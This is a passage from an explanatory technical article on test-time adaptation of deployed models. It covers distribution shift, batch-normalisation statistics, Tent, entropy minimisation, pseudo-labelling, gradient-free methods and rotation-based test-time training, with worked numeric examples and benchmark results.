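# Test-time adaptation and online fine-tuning: how deployed models are updated, how updates go wrong, and how they are controlled

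## Distribution shift and the ways a deployed model can change

Developers normally train a machine-learning model on a fixed collection of examples, test it, release it and leave it unchanged. This works as long as the data in use resemble the training data, but often they don't, for example when a hospital buys a new scanner or a car drives into snow. Engineers call this difference a distribution shift. Test-time adaptation responds by changing the model's internal numbers using the unlabelled inputs that arrive during use. Online fine-tuning continues the training of a deployed model on data or feedback from its use, and keeps the result. Both methods can recover lost accuracy, but they also make the model different from the one tested before release, so they concern safety engineers and regulators as well as researchers.

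### How training works

A model is a function with adjustable numbers called parameters, or weights. A classifier for chest X-rays, for example, takes in an image and outputs predicted probabilities, such as 0.7 for pneumonia and 0.3 for healthy. Training means adjusting the parameters until these outputs fit a set of examples with known answers. A loss measures how far the outputs are from those answers. *Preventing dataset shift from breaking machine-learning biomarkers* (Dockès, Varoquaux and Poline, 2021) uses the squared difference between prediction and truth as its example. Developers want a low loss on future patients, but nobody can compute that, so they minimise the average loss over the training examples instead. This is sound only if future patients come from the same population as the training examples.

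Training adjusts a model's parameters in gradient steps. Suppose a model has a single parameter θ and predicts θ times the input. With θ = 2 and an input of 3, it predicts 6. If the right answer is 9, the squared loss is 9. The gradient is the slope of the loss as θ changes, here −18, so raising θ lowers the loss. The size of the step is the gradient's size times the learning rate. A learning rate of 0.01 gives a step of 0.18, which raises θ to 2.18 and the prediction to 6.54, and lowers the loss to about 6.05. Training repeats this many times, usually averaging the gradients from a group of examples, called a batch, for each step.

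Adaptation in service uses the same arithmetic. Maharana, Mishra and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Test-Time Adaptation in Computer Vision*, write the update as

θₜ₊₁ = θₜ − α ∇L(xₜ; θₜ),

where xₜ is the adaptation batch (the inputs behind this one update), α is the learning rate and ∇L is the gradient of the loss. The starting value θ₀ is the source model, the model as trained and released. The formula contains no right answers, because nobody has supplied any. The loss has to come from the inputs and from the model's own outputs.

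A common way to compute a loss without correct answers is to treat the model's own prediction as correct. This prediction is called a pseudo-label. For the X-ray above, the pseudo-label is "pneumonia". The usual loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives the label, here −ln 0.7, or about 0.36, and a gradient step lowers it by raising the 0.7. If the patient is healthy, the true label would have given a loss of −ln 0.3, or about 1.20, and the step would have lowered the probability of pneumonia instead. Training on a pseudo-label therefore strengthens the model's prediction whether or not it is right. Liang, He and Tan (2023), in *A Comprehensive Survey on Test-Time Adaptation under Distribution Shifts*, list three remedies: clean up the pseudo-labels, drop or down-weight the doubtful ones, or choose a loss that tolerates some errors.

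A system can update a model while keeping its main weights fixed by training an adapter, which is a small set of added weights. The common form, LoRA (low-rank adaptation), adds the product of two thin matrices to a large weight matrix. A 4,096 by 4,096 weight matrix holds about 16.8 million numbers, while two thin matrices of width 8 hold a total of 65,536, or 0.4% as many.

### Three kinds of shift

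Here x is the input and y is the right answer. The joint distribution P(x, y) describes how often each pair occurs, and it factors as either P(x) · P(y | x) or P(y) · P(x | y). The kinds of shift differ in which factor changes.

In a covariate shift, the inputs change but the relation between input and answer stays the same. Maharana and colleagues give the example of a driving model trained in clear weather and deployed in fog and snow. Fog makes a pedestrian look unlike anything in the training set, but the correct label is still "pedestrian". How much the shift harms predictions depends on the model. Dockès and colleagues trained models on 90,000 participants of the UK Biobank health study to predict who smokes, and tested them on 9,000 others, sometimes with a different mix of ages. Training on younger people made predictions for older people worse. Giving extra weight to the training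 examples that most resembled the test population helped a simple linear model but harmed a more flexible one, which already fitted both age groups. A covariate shift alone is therefore not a reason to change a model.

In label shift, the answers become more or less common, but each answer still produces the same kinds of input. *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021), a textbook, recommends assuming label shift when the answer causes the input, as diseases cause symptoms. Suppose a test flags 90% of ill patients (its sensitivity) and clears 90% of healthy ones (its specificity). If half of the 1,000 people tested are ill, it flags 450 ill people and 50 healthy ones, so 90% of flagged patients are ill. This share is the test's positive predictive value. If only 5% are ill, the same test flags 45 ill people and 95 healthy ones, and its positive predictive value falls to about 32%. A doctor who still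 assumed that flagged patients were ill would be wrong about two in three of them.

*AETHER*, an evaluation of a smartphone-video system that monitors the blood supply of surgically transferred tissue, reports this effect. The system had a sensitivity of 0.83 and a specificity of 0.89. Its positive predictive value was 0.71 among study patients, 24% of whom had the complication, but the projected value is about 0.29 at a more realistic complication rate of 5%.

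Label shift can be corrected with a simple calculation that leaves the model's parameters unchanged. The test above flags 50% of people in the first population and 14% in the second, and an operator can measure these rates without any confirmed diagnoses. Solving 0.14 = 0.9p + 0.1(1 − p) gives p = 0.05, the new share of ill patients. When illness and health are equally common, the odds that a flagged patient is ill are 9 to 1. By Bayes' rule, multiplying these by the new odds of illness, 1 to 19, gives odds of 9 to 19, or a probability of 32%. The calculation assumes that sensitivity and specificity have not changed. *Foundational Statistical Principles in Medical Research* treats them as stable for practical purposes, but allows that features of a study or a population can change them. If the flags became rarer because of a new scanner, the same calculation would give a precise but false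 answer.

In a concept shift, the relation between input and answer changes. *Bias Assessment and Data Drift Detection in Medical Image Analysis* (2024) gives the example of patchy cloudy areas on chest X-rays, which radiologists might once have labelled bacterial pneumonia but could label COVID-19 pneumonia after 2020. This is the worst case for any method that works from unlabelled data, because in a pure concept shift the distribution of inputs, P(x), stays the same, and an adapting model cannot detect from the images that its answers are out of date. *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023) calls concept shift the hardest type and concludes that handling it requires a further phase of learning, possibly with new labelled examples.

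Xiao and Snoek (2024), in *Beyond Model Adaptation at Test Time*, found that the large majority of test-time adaptation methods address covariate shift. Most also assume that the test data contains no new categories, so a classifier will label an animal absent from its training set as some other animal.

In practice the kinds of shift can mix, and telling them apart requires knowing how the data arose. Dockès and colleagues simulated the task of estimating a tumour's volume from a CT scan. If researchers discard noisy scans from the training set, they create a covariate shift, in which the relation between scan and volume stays the same. If patients who received a low dose of contrast agent are less likely to enter the training set, the relation itself changes. The cause of a real case can remain unclear. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* reports that the University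 of Michigan paused the alerts of a widely used sepsis model in April 2020, three to four weeks after its first COVID-19 admission, because nurses reported too many of them. Distribution shift could explain the surge. But more than a quarter of patients hospitalised in that first wave needed intensive care or died, so many of the alerts may have been correct but too numerous for the staff to handle, a problem that retraining the model would have been the wrong way to address.

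### ImageNet-C, the standard benchmark

Researchers commonly measure adaptation to covariate shift on ImageNet-C. *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) introduced this benchmark, which applies artificial corruptions to the validation images of ImageNet, a large object-recognition dataset, and keeps their original labels. The 15 types of corruption fall into four groups: noise, blur, weather (snow, frost, fog, brightness) and digital effects such as pixelation. Each type has five levels of severity, for 75 corruptions in all.

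Hendrycks and Dietterich summarize their results with a score called the mean corruption error. For each of the 15 corruption types, they add up a model's error rates over the five severities and divide by the same sum for AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012. They then average the 15 ratios, expressed as percentages. ResNet-50, a later network, scores 76.7, so its error rates on corrupted images are about three-quarters of AlexNet's. On clean images, ResNet-50's error was 23.9% and AlexNet's was 43.5%. The clean error had nearly halved, while the corruption score had fallen by less than a quarter. Hendrycks and Dietterich concluded that relative robustness, the extra error that corruption adds, had hardly changed between the two networks.

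They also asked that nobody train networks on these corruptions, since the point was to test how models cope with unfamiliar ones. Test-time adaptation partly conflicts with that request, because an adapting model takes gradient steps on the corrupted images, though without labels. Its score therefore measures how well it does after some exposure to a corruption, which is not what a frozen model's score measures. Maharana and colleagues describe the usual procedure for long runs as a fixed sequence of corruptions, with 5,000 images of each and a sharp break in between. This also makes the test easier, because real weather changes in a less orderly way.

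### What changes, from what data, and for how long

Engineers have five main ways to change a model once it is deployed.

| Way of changing the model | What changes | Data behind the change | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recomputed statistics | The averages and spreads with which the model rescales its internal signals | Unlabelled inputs, with no gradient step | One batch, or as long as the operator keeps a running average |
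| Episodic adaptation | A few weights, an adapter or sometimes every weight | The current input, batch or task | Until the system restores the source model |
| Continual adaptation | The same | A stream of unlabelled inputs | Indefinitely, each update building on the last |
| Online fine-tuning on feedback | Weights or an adapter | Corrections, ratings or outcomes from use | Kept |
| Periodic retraining | Any or all weights, outside service | Collected data, usually with labels | Until the next released version |

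The rows overlap. *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (Niu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) rightly treats the evidence behind an update and the lifetime of that update as separate choices. The same code for updating a model after every batch can be episodic or continual, depending on whether the operator then resets the model. Lifetime matters most for safety, because a bad update in an episodic system spoils only one episode, while in a continual system all later updates build on it.

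Liang and colleagues classify test-time adaptation methods by the form in which the test data arrive, here unlabelled batches b₁ to bₘ. In test-time batch adaptation, the system adapts to each batch separately, so b₁ does not affect the predictions for b₂. In online test-time adaptation, it goes through the batches once, in order, and carries over what it has learned. In test-time domain adaptation, it collects all m batches and passes over them several times before giving final predictions. This makes test-time domain adaptation suitable for an archive of scans but unsuitable for a car, which needs predictions immediately.

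Older techniques adapt a model only before release. Domain adaptation trains on labelled source data together with unlabelled data from the place of use, and domain generalisation trains on several varied sources in the hope of covering places nobody has sampled. Maharana and colleagues stress that both deliver a frozen model. Such a model cannot recover if conditions move beyond what its developers anticipated, but it stays exactly as tested. Periodic retraining keeps this advantage because the model is locked between releases, meaning that its parameters do not change in service.

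Some systems change their behaviour without changing their weights. In in-context learning, a language model picks up a task from examples in the user's prompt. In retrieval, the system looks up documents and adds them to the prompt, so replacing the documents changes the answers but not the parameters. Niu and colleagues draw a boundary that excludes the temporary working state of ordinary inference but includes a memory that the system writes to during use and consults later. There is a case for including such a memory, since it can grow stale, take in false entries or leak one person's data to another. The case for drawing the boundary at the weights is practical, because an operator can read and delete a memory entry, whereas a gradient step changes thousands of numbers that nobody can interpret and can alter answers to questions unrelated to the data behind it.

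A chatbot that trains a LoRA adapter on a user's messages during one conversation and deletes it at the end is doing episodic adaptation, with the conversation as the episode. This resembles in-context learning, because the effect of the messages disappears when the conversation ends. However, the system has taken gradient steps on a loss, so for the rest of the conversation its answers come from parameter values that nobody tested. The main weights stay fixed, but the user gets the combined output of the main weights and the adapter, and a harmful answer does the same harm even if the adapter is later deleted. Deletion does ensure that harmful changes to the adapter can't accumulate across conversations or affect other users.

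The label depends on whether the operator deletes the adapter. If the operator saves it for the user's next visit, the same code performs continual adaptation. If the operator deletes the adapter but stores the conversation to help train next year's model, that is periodic retraining. If the adapter learned from the user's thumbs-up and thumbs-down before the operator deleted it, it fits no row of the table cleanly, because it uses the data of online fine-tuning but lasts only one episode. A safety reviewer would then have to check whether the ratings can be trusted and whether the deletion works.

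## Adapting from unlabelled inputs: normalisation statistics and entropy minimisation

Recomputing a model's normalisation means and variances on new inputs is the mildest way to change it after deployment, and in many image classifiers it recovers much of the accuracy lost to blur, noise or fog. Entropy minimisation goes further by taking gradient steps that make the model's predictions more confident. More recent methods drop the gradient steps, mainly to save time and memory.

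### Batch normalisation

An image classifier processes a picture in layers, and each layer outputs a set of channels. A channel is a grid of numbers that records how strongly some pattern, such as a vertical edge, appears at each place in the image. The numbers may be large in one channel and tiny in another, which slows training down. Batch normalisation puts all channels on a common scale. For a value x in a channel, it computes

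y = γ · (x − μ)/σ + β,

where μ is the channel's mean and σ is its standard deviation, a measure of spread. The scale γ and the shift β are ordinary parameters, which the network learns in training.

During training, the layer computes μ and σ from the current batch. In use, it may receive only one image at a time, so it needs values from elsewhere. The standard solution, described in *Test-time Batch Normalization* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2022), is to keep running averages of μ and σ² throughout training and use these stored values afterwards. The prediction for one image then never depends on which other images arrive with it.

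The stored values suit data that resemble the training data. Suppose a channel has a stored mean of 0.5 and a stored standard deviation of 0.1, but on foggy test images its mean is 0.7 and its standard deviation is 0.05. With γ = 1 and β = 0, normalising an input of 0.75 with the stored values gives (0.75 − 0.5)/0.1 = 2.5, which seldom occurred in training. Normalising it with the test values gives (0.75 − 0.7)/0.05 = 1.0, the same result as an input of 0.6 from a clean training image. If the fog has only shifted and squeezed the channel's values, using the test values undoes its effect and the next layer can work as before.

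A handful of images gives a poor estimate of a mean or a spread. Schneider, Rusak and colleagues (2020), in *Improving robustness against common corruptions by covariate shift adaptation*, therefore blended the stored (s) and test (t) statistics:

μ = N/(N+n) · μₛ + n/(N+n) · μₜ,  σ² = N/(N+n) · σₛ² + n/(N+n) · σₜ².

Here n is the number of test images, and the engineer chooses N. The stored statistics count as much as N test images. In the foggy example, with N = 16 and n = 8, the blended mean is 0.57 and the blended standard deviation is 0.087, so the input of 0.75 becomes about 2.1. With n = 64, it becomes about 1.4.

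On ImageNet-C, the benchmark of corrupted images, this lowered the mean corruption error of ResNet-50 from 76.7 to 62.2 when the network could use all the images of a corruption. Eight images were enough to reach 65.0, and a single image gave 71.4. Every family of ImageNet networks that Schneider and colleagues tried improved, typically by about 10 points. Later methods have beaten these scores, but the experiment still helps explain the errors. They fell without any change to the network's weights, so the patterns it relied on must still have been present in the corrupted images, and much of the damage came from those patterns being on the wrong scale.

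In the same paper, Schneider and colleagues report cases where the method fails. When they shuffled the corruptions so that each batch mixed fog, blur and noise, the error hardly moved (61.1% before, 60.9% after), because no single mean and spread suits such a batch. On ImageNet-A, a set of unmodified photographs chosen because ResNet-50 misclassifies them, the error stayed above 99%. A very large network pretrained on 3.5 billion Instagram images got slightly worse, from 45.7 to 47.3. Given that last result, they went too far in suggesting that engineers should always adapt the statistics when they expect unfamiliar images.

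Recomputing the normalisation statistics also makes the prediction for an image depend on the rest of its batch, so the same scan can get a different answer on a different day. Accuracy scores do not capture this inconsistency, which is worse when batches are small or unbalanced.

### Tent

Recomputing the statistics leaves the learned scales γ and shifts β alone. Wang, Shelhamer and colleagues (2020), in *Tent*, adjusted these too, using a loss that needs no labels. The loss is the entropy of the prediction, which measures how widely the model spreads its probabilities:

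H = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ,

where pᵢ is the probability of class i. If one class has a probability of 1, the entropy is zero. With three classes, entropy is highest when each has a probability of one third, at ln 3, or about 1.10 nats (the unit that goes with natural logarithms). Tent works as follows:

1. The system discards the stored means and standard deviations and freezes every parameter except the scales and shifts of the normalisation layers. These make up less than 1% of the total.
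2. An adaptation batch arrives, of 64 images in the ImageNet experiments. The network computes μ and σ from this batch at each layer and outputs its predictions.
3. The system computes the entropy of each prediction and averages it over the batch.
4. It computes the gradient of this average for each γ and β and takes one step downhill: γ ← γ − α ∂H/∂γ, and likewise for β.
5. The next batch arrives, and the system continues from the new values.

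(A diagram in the paper has plus signs in step 4, which would raise the entropy instead.) Because the predictions come before the update, a batch benefits from its own update only if the system runs the network again.

With only one image, the system could trivially lower the entropy by assigning all the probability to the most likely class. Wang and colleagues tried to prevent this by sharing a few scales and shifts across the whole batch, so that each change has to suit many images at once. They also wanted to protect what the network had learned, since its weights are all that remains of the training data after deployment. In their experiments, updating every weight never improved on the source model.

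Tent reached an error of 44.0% on ImageNet-C, compared with 49.9% for recomputed statistics alone and 50.2% for a network trained on specially designed noise. These are plain error rates, so they are not comparable with the mean corruption errors above. Most of the total gain, however, comes from recomputing the statistics. On CIFAR-10-C, a similar benchmark with small images and ten classes, the source model's error at the highest severity was 40.8%. Recomputing the statistics reduced it to 17.3% and Tent reduced it to 14.3%, so nearly nine-tenths of the improvement needed no gradient steps.

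Tent's gradient steps also depend on the recomputed statistics. Yang and colleagues ran these steps on a network with a lower starting error. With recomputed statistics, the steps reduced its error on CIFAR-10-C from 10.9% to 9.2%. With the stored statistics, they raised it from 11.2% to 17.7%. One plausible reason is that recomputed statistics subtract any change that all the images in a batch share, so the steps can't easily lower the entropy by pushing every image towards the same class. An engineer who keeps the stored statistics to make predictions repeatable should therefore not expect Tent to work.

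### What an entropy step does

A classifier first computes a raw score for each class, called a logit and written zᵢ, and then converts the logits into probabilities with the softmax formula, pᵢ = exp(zᵢ)/Σ exp(zⱼ). Raising zᵢ raises pᵢ at the rate pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) and lowers each other pⱼ at the rate pᵢpⱼ. *STAG* (2024), which describes another adaptation method, starts its derivation of the entropy gradient from these rates. The derivative of −p ln p is −(ln p + 1), so combining the two gives

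∂H/∂zᵢ = −pᵢ(ln pᵢ + 1) + pᵢ Σ pⱼ(ln pⱼ + 1).

The sum on the right equals 1 − H, because the probabilities add up to 1. The ones cancel, which leaves

∂H/∂zᵢ = −pᵢ(ln pᵢ + H).

A prediction of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 for three classes has an entropy of about 0.90 nats. The gradient of the entropy with respect to the leading class's logit is −0.6 × (−0.51 + 0.90), or about −0.23, and for the other two logits it is about +0.09 and +0.14. A gradient descent step therefore raises the leading logit and lowers the others. If the system could change the logits directly, a step of size 1 would turn the probabilities into about 0.68, 0.24 and 0.08. Tent changes the logits only by adjusting the scales and shifts, so the real change also depends on the other images in the batch.

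Like pseudo-labelling, this calculation does not use the true label. If the true label is the second class, training on it would use the gradients 0.6, −0.7 and 0.1, which move each of the first two logits the opposite way.

The formula also implies that a logit rises if its probability is above e^(−H), which is about 0.41 in the example, and falls if it is below. When all classes are equally likely, every gradient is zero, so the step changes nothing. When two classes are nearly tied, at 0.48 and 0.47 with 0.05 for a third, both of their logits rise at first, but the larger rises slightly faster, and after repeated steps its class has nearly all the probability. This is a problem when both labels are correct, as in a photograph of a dog and a bicycle. *Multi-Label Test-Time Adaptation with Bound Entropy Minimization* (2025) makes this objection and proposes a modified loss that raises a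 whole set of likely labels together. *Local Margin Restoration for Test-Time Adaptation of Vision-Language Models* (2026) objects that the gradient acts on every class, so it sharpens the whole distribution when it may be enough to separate the top few answers.

### The argument for minimising entropy

If an entropy step strengthens wrong answers as readily as right ones, it is not obvious why it should reduce errors at all. The usual argument has two premises:

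1. Confident predictions are more often correct than doubtful ones.
2. The classes form separate clusters in the network's internal representation, with few inputs in between.

Given these premises, updates driven by the confident images in a batch mostly improve the shared parameters. Making predictions more confident also moves the boundary between classes into the gaps between clusters. Images the model was unsure about then fall on the same side as the confident images in their cluster, including some that were on the wrong side before.

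Wang and colleagues support premise 1 with data from CIFAR-100-C, where predictions with lower entropy had lower error rates. But this is weak evidence that lowering the entropy of a given prediction improves it. They also compared the change in entropy with the change in the true loss, and the rank correlation (1 for perfect agreement, 0 for none) was only 0.22.

Premise 1 fails when the source model is confidently wrong. *Multi-Hypothesis Test-Time Adaptation to Mitigate Underspecification* (2026) proves that the loss cannot detect this. With two classes, probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 have the same entropy, so two models that are equally confident but give opposite labels to some of the images have the same loss. Which one the method reaches depends on where it started. Tent failed in this way when it adapted a classifier trained on MNIST, a set of clean handwritten digits, to photographs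 of house numbers, raising its error from 71.3% to 79.8%.

Premise 2 may matter more. *The Entropy Enigma* (2024) reports that in the first steps of adaptation, test images move close to the centres of the training classes. It also reports that entropy minimisation works nearly as well when the model adapts only to images it initially misclassified. This is hard to explain if the method relies on correct pseudo-labels for those images. It makes more sense if the distribution shift has displaced whole clusters, and a few shared scale and shift parameters are enough to move them back.

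ResNet-50 also starts with every answer wrong on ImageNet-A, but adaptation barely helps there. In *If your data distribution shifts, use self-learning*, Rusak, Schneider and colleagues (2021) adapted the network and raised its accuracy from 0% to 0.13%, about what random guessing would achieve. ImageNet-A contains difficult natural photographs, and the network probably never formed the right clusters for them, so adaptation had none to move back.

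*Entropy is not Enough for Test-Time Adaptation* (2024) shows when an entropy-minimisation step on a single image makes two classes harder to tell apart. Suppose a model scores each image with two features, shape (positive for a cow, negative for a camel) and background (positive for grass), and gives both a weight of 1. In the test data, the average cow is at (1, 0.2) and the average camel is at (−1, −0.2), so shape separates the animals well and background barely does. The model then receives an image of a camel on grass, at (−1, 2), and labels it a cow because its score is −1 + 2 = 1. The entropy step strengthens this answer by adding a multiple of (−1, 2) to the weights. With a multiple of 0.1, the weight on shape falls to 0.9 and the weight on background rises to 1.2. The gap between the average cow's score and the average camel's score shrinks from 2.4 to 2.28.

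In general, the gap shrinks when the image's features, multiplied by +1 or −1 according to its predicted label, point away from the difference between the two class averages. An operator can't check this condition directly, because computing the class averages requires the true labels. The model could also have labelled the camel "cow" with very high confidence if the grass had filled more of the picture, so discarding low-confidence predictions would not reliably remove such images.

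### The self-learning study

Rusak and colleagues call these methods self-learning because the model trains on its own outputs. They compared entropy minimisation with several kinds of pseudo-label on networks ranging from ResNet-50, with 26 million parameters, to EfficientNet-L2, with 480 million. They adapted the networks without the original training data, and in most experiments they changed only the scales and shifts.

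Adaptation depends heavily on the learning rate and the number of passes over the data, and it is easy to pick values that happen to suit the test set. Rusak and colleagues instead tuned both on four corruptions that ImageNet-C keeps apart from its 15 test corruptions, then applied the same settings to the test corruptions and to other large datasets. This makes their study more credible than most. The tuning still needs labelled images, which the operator of a deployed system may not have for the conditions that matter.

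They also proposed a loss that limits the damage from wrong pseudo-labels. The usual loss, −ln p for a pseudo-label with probability p, has a gradient of size 1 − p with respect to the label's logit, so the most doubtful labels have the largest effect (0.9 at p = 0.1, against 0.4 at p = 0.6). The robust loss is (1 − p^q)/q, with q between 0 and 1, and its gradient has size p^q(1 − p). With q = 0.8, this is 0.14 at p = 0.1 and 0.27 at p = 0.6, so doubtful labels count for less. Ordinary pseudo-labelling worked best when the system ignored images below a confidence threshold, but with the robust loss, using all the images was slightly better.

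On ImageNet-C, the robust pseudo-labels reduced ResNet-50's mean corruption error from 76.7 to 50.5, and entropy minimisation reduced it to 51.6. Tent with its original settings had reached 53.5, and recomputed statistics alone 62.2. Self-learning reduced the error of the best network, EfficientNet-L2, from 28.3 to 22.0. It also reduced the error of a network trained on the 3.5 billion Instagram images from 51.7 to 40.9, where recomputed statistics had made no difference. Entropy minimisation was slightly better than the robust loss on most of the small-image datasets.

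These gains are large, but a better source model can help more. EfficientNet-L2 without adaptation (28.3) did far better than ResNet-50 with the best adaptation (50.5). An operator who can run the larger network gains more from it than from adapting the smaller one, and can leave it unchanged after deployment.

Self-learning also made the predicted probabilities less trustworthy. Rusak and colleagues measured this with the expected calibration error, which groups predictions by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy. For ResNet-50 it rose from 2.3 to 10.6 percentage points on average, and from 2.9 to 18.7 at the highest severity. The paper prints identical figures for the two losses, which may be a copying error, but one would expect an increase from a loss that raises confidence whether or not the prediction is right. A hospital that sends only low-confidence scans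 to a radiologist would then catch a smaller share of the model's errors. Accuracy on clean images also fell somewhat, and training too long with either loss made the model collapse.

The study tested the limits of the methods on six styles of image, including clip art, paintings and quick line drawings. Adaptation reduced ResNet-50's error on clip art from 76.0% to 63.6%, but on the line drawings it raised the error of every reported network, which was already very high. On infographics the strongest network, EfficientNet-L2, did worst. Its error rose from 77.9% to 94.3%, while ResNet-50's fell from 89.6% to 85.1%. Rusak and colleagues suggest that adaptation fails where the starting error is high, because the pseudo-labels are then poor. That can't fully explain the infographics results, since ResNet-50 started with the higher error and still improved. An operator therefore can't assume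 that a method is safe for a strong model because it helped a weaker one on the same images.

### Adapting without gradient steps

Computing a gradient takes a lot of memory and processing, because the system has to store the intermediate results of every layer and then work backwards through the network. This strains a small computer in a car or a camera. Many current image models are vision transformers, which generally have no batch normalisation statistics to recompute. Several recent methods therefore work on the embedding, the list of numbers that the network computes for an image just before the final classification.

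NEO (Murphy, Danilowski and colleagues, 2025) keeps a running mean of the embeddings of all test images so far and subtracts it from each new embedding before the final layer. Suppose dogs lie at −2 and cats at +2 on a single axis, with the boundary at 0. A corruption that adds 3 to every embedding moves the cats to +5 and the dogs to +1, which is on the cats' side of the boundary. The mean of a balanced set of test images is now 3, and subtracting it returns the dogs to −2 and the cats to +2.

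The example assumes that clean embeddings average to zero. Murphy and colleagues justify this with the theory of neural collapse, in which the embeddings of each class gather tightly around their mean late in training, and the class means spread out evenly around a common centre. Earlier work had shown that this centre is at zero for networks trained with the usual classification loss, equally common classes and a penalty on large weights. NEO can then estimate the displacement without any training data. Real networks meet these conditions only roughly, so Murphy and colleagues tested the correction under strong noise. They compared the embeddings of noisy images with those of the clean originals by cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and −1 for opposite ones. The similarity rose from −0.44 to 0.49 after the subtraction, a large improvement that still leaves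 much of the damage.

With 512 images per corruption, NEO raised the accuracy of ViT-Base, a mid-sized vision transformer, from 55.6% to 59.2% on ImageNet-C. The best of seven other methods reached 58.4%, and Tent reached 56.3%. However, nearly half of NEO's average gain comes from one of the 15 corruptions, low contrast, where accuracy rose from 32.6% to 58.2%. The average gain over the other 14 was about 2 points, and accuracy on each of the three types of noise rose by only 0.7 points. This uneven improvement fits the method, which can only remove a displacement that all images share.

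The correction takes almost no extra time or memory. On a Jetson Orin Nano, a small computer for embedded devices, Murphy and colleagues found that NEO was the only method they tested that increased neither the running time nor the peak memory. It stores only one vector, so an operator can undo the adaptation by setting that vector to zero. The basic version gives equal weight to every image since the start, which is unsuitable when conditions change. A second version gradually reduces the weight of older images, but the operator must choose one setting. So far the evidence covers only vision transformers.

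A single shared displacement cannot describe a shift that moves cats and dogs differently. Zhang, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Backpropagation-Free Test-Time Adaptation via Probabilistic Gaussian Alignment*, instead track each class separately. Their method works with CLIP, a model that classifies an image by comparing its embedding with embeddings of the class names. It treats the embeddings of each class as a Gaussian cloud, with its own mean μₖ and a spread Σ (a covariance matrix) that all classes share. The score of class k for an embedding x is then

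wₖ · x + bₖ, where wₖ = Σ⁻¹μₖ and bₖ = −½ μₖ · Σ⁻¹μₖ.

With a single feature and two classes, this rule puts the boundary halfway between the two means. If cats have a mean of 0 and dogs a mean of 4, the boundary is at 2, and an input of 2.5 counts as a dog. If the test images show cats around 1 and dogs around 5, the boundary should move to about 3, and the same input should count as a cat.

The means start from text descriptions of the classes. For each class, the system then stores up to 16 of the images it has classified most confidently, and sets the class mean to 90% of their average plus 10% of the starting value. The current image affects the means used for its own prediction only if the system has stored it. The final prediction combines the Gaussian score with CLIP's original prediction and the labels of similar stored images. The system calculates all of this directly, without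 iterative optimisation.

On ImageNet-C, accuracy rose from 25.5% to 28.6% when images arrived one at a time, and to 30.3% when the system had the whole test set in advance. By default, the method used class descriptions from a GPT language model. With CLIP's simplest wording it reached 27.5%, so roughly a third of the 3.1-point gain came from the descriptions rather than the test images.

Zhang and colleagues also measured computing requirements on ordinary ImageNet images, using a single graphics card. They compared their method with TPT, which takes gradient steps on the text prompt; TPS, which also takes gradient steps; and TDA, which stores test images classified with high confidence but doesn't model the classes as Gaussians.

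| Method | Gradient steps | Accuracy | Time | Memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP without adaptation | No | 66.7% | 8 min | 0.79 GB |
| TPT | Yes | 69.0% | 9 h 45 min | 4.29 GB |
| TPS | Yes | 70.4% | 1 h 19 min | 1.71 GB |
| TDA | No | 69.5% | 50 min | 0.84 GB |
| Gaussian alignment | No | 70.9% | 1 h 11 min | 0.93 GB |

Gaussian alignment is about eight times faster than TPT, but it still takes nearly nine times as long as CLIP alone. Its advantage over TPS is mostly that it uses less memory. Avoiding gradient steps therefore doesn't by itself keep overhead low, and NEO's overhead is negligible because it does so little computation.

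Leaving the network's weights unchanged doesn't make adaptation safe either. When Zhang and colleagues removed the store of confident images and let the system re-estimate the shared spread from its ongoing predictions, accuracy on ImageNet-C fell from 25.5% to 9.6%. The system had estimated the shape of its classes from its own unreliable labels, then used that estimate to label the next images. Even the full method assumes that each class forms a single cloud of the same shape, which Zhang and colleagues acknowledge may not hold for complex real data. A class such as "chair", which covers both office chairs and deckchairs, could easily form two clouds.

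## Test-time training and online fine-tuning of vision and language models

Entropy minimisation and pseudo-labelling train a model on its own predictions. Test-time training adds a second task whose correct answer the system can get from any input. For example, it can rotate an unlabelled photograph and train the model to predict the rotation. If this task relies on the same features as recognising the object in the photograph, training on it may also improve recognition. Researchers have since built similar tasks from text for language models. Separately, at least one company retrains its deployed models every few hours on its users' reactions.

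### Predicting an image's rotation

*Test-Time Training with Self-Supervision for Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2019) uses a Y-shaped network. The shared lower layers, with parameters θₑ, extract features from the image and pass them to two branches. The main branch names the object, and the other predicts which rotation the system has applied to the image (0, 90, 180 or 270 degrees). Before release, the developers train the shared layers and both branches together on the sum of the two losses. Engineers therefore can't add the method to a finished classifier, although they can add Tent to one.

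When a test image arrives, the system does the following:

1. It makes a batch of randomly cropped and mirrored copies of the image and rotates them.
2. It computes the rotation loss lₛ on the batch and takes a gradient step on the shared layers: θₑ ← θₑ − η∇lₛ, where η is the learning rate. It repeats this ten times with fresh copies.
3. The main branch, which has not changed, classifies the image from the updated features.
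4. The system discards the update and returns to the source model.

This standard version is episodic. Sun and colleagues also tested a continual version, which takes one step per image and keeps it.

On CIFAR-10.1, a set of new photographs collected to resemble the CIFAR-10 test set as closely as possible, an ordinary network had an error of 17.4%. Training on both tasks, without any adaptation, reduced the error to 16.7%, and the standard version of test-time training reduced it to 15.9%, so nearly half the gain came before deployment. On the most severe corruptions of ImageNet-C, the continual version more than tripled the accuracy for many corruption types, and accuracy was still rising after 50,000 images. However, each of these runs used images with only one type of corruption, in shuffled order.

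### When the second task helps

Let lₘ be the loss on the main task. After a small step on the rotation loss, it becomes approximately

lₘ(θ − η∇lₛ) ≈ lₘ(θ) − η⟨∇lₘ, ∇lₛ⟩.

The last term contains the inner product of the two gradients, which is the sum of the products of their matching entries. It is positive when the gradients are less than 90 degrees apart. Suppose a model has two parameters, with ∇lₘ = (3, 1) and ∇lₛ = (1, −1). The inner product is 3 − 1 = 2, so a step with η = 0.01 lowers the main loss by about 0.02. If ∇lₛ were (−1, 1), a step with the same η would raise the main loss by about 0.02.

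Sun and colleagues proved that if the main loss is smooth and convex, a small enough step lowers it whenever the inner product is positive. Neural network losses are not convex, so the researchers also tested the condition experimentally. Across 75 corrupted test sets, the correlation between the average inner product and the improvement in error was 0.93 for the standard version and 0.89 for the continual one. These correlations use averages over whole test sets, so they don't show that the condition predicts what happens to a single image. An operator also can't compute the inner product during deployment, because ∇lₘ requires the true label.

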